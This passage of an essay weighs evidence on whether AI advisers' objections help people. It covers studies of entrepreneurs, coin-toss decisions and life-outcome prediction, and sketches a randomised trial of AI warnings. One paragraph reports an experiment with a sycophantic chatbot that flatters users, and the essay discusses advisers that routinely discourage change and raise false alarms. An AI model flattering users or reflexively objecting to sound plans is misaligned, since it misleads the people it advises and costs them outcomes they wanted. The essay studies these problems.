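It is less certain why weaker owners did worse. In their February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues thought it was because these owners asked for help with harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, concludes that both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. Weaker owners tended to choose generic suggestions, such as cutting prices and advertising more, which often reduced their margins, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps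 the Best and Hurts the Rest*. Stronger owners chose suggestions that suited their business, such as finding another source of power during blackouts. The second explanation is plausible, but it also comes from exploring the data afterwards.

If it is right, the weaker owners needed someone to tell them which suggestions to ignore. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School there is some evidence that human coaches can help with this. An AI that objected to a bad price cut might help too, but the trial can't show whether it would, because the researchers randomised access to the assistant, not individual pieces of advice.

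*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to testing objections. It assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks, on topics chosen to involve a questionable action, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers also recorded what people did as a result of the advice. This design can compare the effects of being challenged and being flattered. But the researchers fixed each chatbot's attitude beforehand, so the challenging one disputed good and bad plans alike. The choice of topics also left few chances to observe a false alarm, since each involved a questionable action.

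### Letting a coin decide

Many objections amount to advice not to make a change. The best test of such advice comes from an experiment that had no adviser. In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2020) invited people struggling with a decision to settle it with a coin toss on his website. He recruited them in 2013 through the *Freakonomics* podcast and blog, other websites and newspapers, and they made 22,511 usable tosses. The questions included "Should I quit my job?" (2,186 tosses) and "Should I start my own business?" (893). Heads usually meant making the change and tails meant leaving things as they were. Levitt surveyed people two and six months later, and about 30 percent of them also named a friend or relative he could survey.

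People who made an important change were about one point happier after six months, on a ten-point scale, than people who didn't. This could be because happier or luckier people are more likely to make changes. The coin toss avoids this problem because its result didn't depend on what anyone was like. It also influenced decisions on important questions, where people who got heads were 11 percentage points more likely to make the change than people who got tails.

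Levitt estimated the effect of changing by dividing the difference in happiness between the heads and tails groups by the difference in the share of people who changed. After six months, the heads group was about 0.24 points happier. If the coin affected happiness only by altering decisions, the whole difference came from the 11 in 100 people whose decision it altered, so changing made those people about 2.2 points happier (0.24 ÷ 0.11). Economists call this an instrumental variable estimate. The ranges in the table follow from Levitt's standard errors.

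| Question | Extra people who changed after heads | Effect of changing on happiness at six months | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All important questions | 11 in 100 | +2.2 | 0.9 to 3.4 |
| Quit my job | 7 in 100 | +5.2 | 0.7 to 9.7 |
| Break up | 16 in 100 | +2.7 | 0.2 to 5.2 |
| Start my own business | 8 in 100 | +5.3 | −5.9 to 16.4 |
| All less important questions | 30 in 100 | −0.1 | −0.5 to 0.3 |

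The estimate for starting a business is useless because it implies a change of 16 points on a ten-point scale. The combined result for important questions is more informative. People who are truly torn should do about equally well on average whichever option they choose. These people did better when they changed, which suggests that they had been too cautious. An adviser that routinely tells undecided people not to change would therefore probably raise many false alarms. The effect on happiness was small and uncertain after two months, so a trial that stopped then would have missed it.

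The participants were unusual, though, being mostly young, male, educated followers of *Freakonomics* who liked the idea of tossing a coin. Levitt received only 8,159 surveys at six months, partly because the experiment ended before some were due. People who had followed the coin toss were more likely to reply, and he calculates that this may account for 25 to 30 percent of the coin's apparent effect on important decisions at six months. He found no sign that happy people replied more often after heads than after tails, which would have been a more serious bias.

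The division also magnifies small errors. If getting heads made people happier by 0.05 points regardless of what they then did, it would add about 0.45 points to the estimated effect of changing.

The result is little help in judging objections to plans that people have already settled on. The coin changed the decisions of people who were willing to be swayed by it, whereas Maya has chosen her café and worked out what it is worth to her. A coin toss also doesn't depend on the merits of the plan. Even if most undecided people should make the change, a good adviser could still pick out those who shouldn't.

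### How far anyone can predict one life

An adviser can pick those people out only if their results are predictable. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a large test of this, the Fragile Families Challenge. Research teams received data on 4,242 American families, most of it gathered between a child's birth and age nine. The 12,942 variables came from interviews with parents, teachers and children, and from tests and home visits. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and perseverance, whether the household faced hardship or eviction, and whether the main carer lost a job or joined a training scheme. They could see the results for half of the families and had to predict the rest.

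The organisers measured how much each entry reduced the average squared error compared with predicting the average for everyone. The best of the 160 entries reduced that error by about 20 percent for grades and hardship and about 5 percent for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well.

Suppose 70 percent of cafés close. A calibrated forecaster that gave half of them a 60 percent chance of closing and the other half an 80 percent chance would reduce the error by about 5 percent. With Maya's threshold at 60 percent, this forecaster could not confidently recommend any café. The adviser in the earlier example reduced the error by 29 percent by separating cafés with a 90 percent chance of closing from those with a 40 percent chance. No team reduced the error by that much for any of the six outcomes.

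A café's outcome may be easier to predict than a child's, because the adviser can examine a specific plan. The competition also took place in 2017, before modern language models, so it can't show what current systems would achieve. But better methods alone might not have helped much, because the size of the errors depended mainly on which family the teams were predicting and hardly at all on the technique. To do much better, a newer model would probably need information that the data lacked.

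An objection can still be right when outcomes are hard to predict, but an adviser that often gives 95 percent probabilities for individual lives is suspect. The Challenge also clearly shows that forecasters can agree and still be wrong. For every outcome, even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth.

### A trial of objections

A trial designed for objections could find out whether a panel's verdicts identify the warnings that help people. It would work like this:

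1. **Collect the plan.** Maya describes her café, says what success and closure are worth to her, and agrees that the study may hold back some of the AI's comments.
2. **Form the objection.** The AI writes its complete reply, including any objection and forecast. The researchers store it before anyone knows whether Maya will see it.
3. **Record the verdict.** A blinded panel estimates the chance of closure, and the researchers use Maya's threshold to classify the objection as sound, unsound or undetermined.
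4. **Randomise.** A computer decides whether Maya sees the full reply or the same reply without the objection.
5. **Follow everyone.** The researchers record which option each person chose and how it turned out, including for people who kept their jobs, and value the results by the figures each person gave at the start.

The comparison includes only people whose plans drew an objection, so the two groups differ only in whether they saw the objection. The first Penda study used part of this design by storing the warnings that clinicians without the tool never saw.

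Suppose half of the objections are sound, meaning the café has a 70 percent chance of closing, and half are false alarms, where the chance is 40 percent. 80 percent of people open their café if they don't see an objection, and 40 percent do if they see one. Each sound objection that stops someone saves 15,000 dollars on average, and each false alarm that stops someone costs 30,000. The table shows the average effect of showing an objection, in dollars per person.

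| How often the panel is right | Objections it judged sound | Objections it judged unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Always | +6,000 | −12,000 |
| 75 percent of the time | +1,500 | −7,500 |
| 50 percent (no better than a coin) | −3,000 | −3,000 |

In every row, showing all the objections costs people 3,000 dollars each on average. Measuring only this average would show that the adviser is harmful but would give no information about its individual objections. The gap between the columns shows whether the panel can tell good objections from bad ones. If it can, graders have reason to trust similar verdicts on plans whose results nobody will see.

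Detecting this gap by the usual statistical standards would take about 1,200 people if the panel were always right and about 5,100 if it were right 75 percent of the time. The UK trial had 2,302 participants and needed to follow them for only a few weeks, while this trial would take two years.

The group that didn't see the objection would also be a better test of the AI's forecasts than a record of ignored warnings, because 80 percent of its members would open their cafés and few results would be missing.

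Researchers could use Levitt's division to estimate the effect on people whose decision the objection changed. For sound objections, this gives $6,000 ÷ 0.4, or $15,000. But an objection can also help someone who goes ahead, such as by prompting Maya to negotiate a shorter lease, and the division would wrongly attribute that benefit to the people who stayed away. The plain difference between the groups avoids this problem.

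Even the simple difference between the two groups depends on what the other group reads. Cheng and colleagues found that people often take a neutral reply as approval. If Maya asks whether to open and gets only tips on choosing a coffee machine, the trial compares an objection with apparent encouragement. The neutral reply should include a note that it doesn't assess whether the plan is a good idea.

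A trial of any size can measure only how much objections with a similar verdict help people on average, so it can't show whether the one Maya received was right.

### When withholding a warning is wrong

People will agree to go without AI for research. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes a 625-person experiment that paid for giving up AI assistants and used a browser extension to block the services for those assigned to abstain. Those people knew what they were giving up, but someone who agrees to miss an unspecified warning can't know whether it concerns a minor problem, such as a dull menu, or a serious one, such as a ruinous lease.

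The panel's verdict makes this harder to justify. Once the panel has judged an objection sound, the researchers have good reason to think that withholding it will leave someone worse off, by an average of 6,000 dollars in the example. Sealing the verdict until the end would keep the researchers from knowing this, but it would not protect Maya. Showing an objection the panel has judged unsound also needs justification, since it costs 12,000 dollars on average.

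Medical researchers usually justify assigning treatments at random by genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. By that standard, a trial should never withhold a warning about a danger to life, an unaffordable debt or harm to someone else. It also should never withhold a decisive fact that the person doesn't know, such as the landlord's application to demolish the building. Luettgau and colleagues were similarly cautious in the UK trial, where they blocked messages that their grader flagged. They also did not experimentally vary the severity of people's problems because they thought it would be ethically very challenging.

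Restricting the trial to close calls would make it safer but far less informative. If it included only plans with a 58 or 62 percent chance of closure, withholding a sound objection would cost a person just 1,200 dollars on average. But even with a perfect panel, the researchers would need about 70,000 people to detect the difference between sound and unsound objections.

A more practical compromise is to give everyone the facts and the forecast, and randomise only the recommendation. Every participant in Maya's position would learn about the three rival cafés, the five-year lease and the 70 percent chance of closure, so nobody would sign a lease without knowing the risk. Only half would also read "keep the job". The recommendation alone would probably change fewer decisions, so the trial would still have to be large, and it would test only the last step of the objection.
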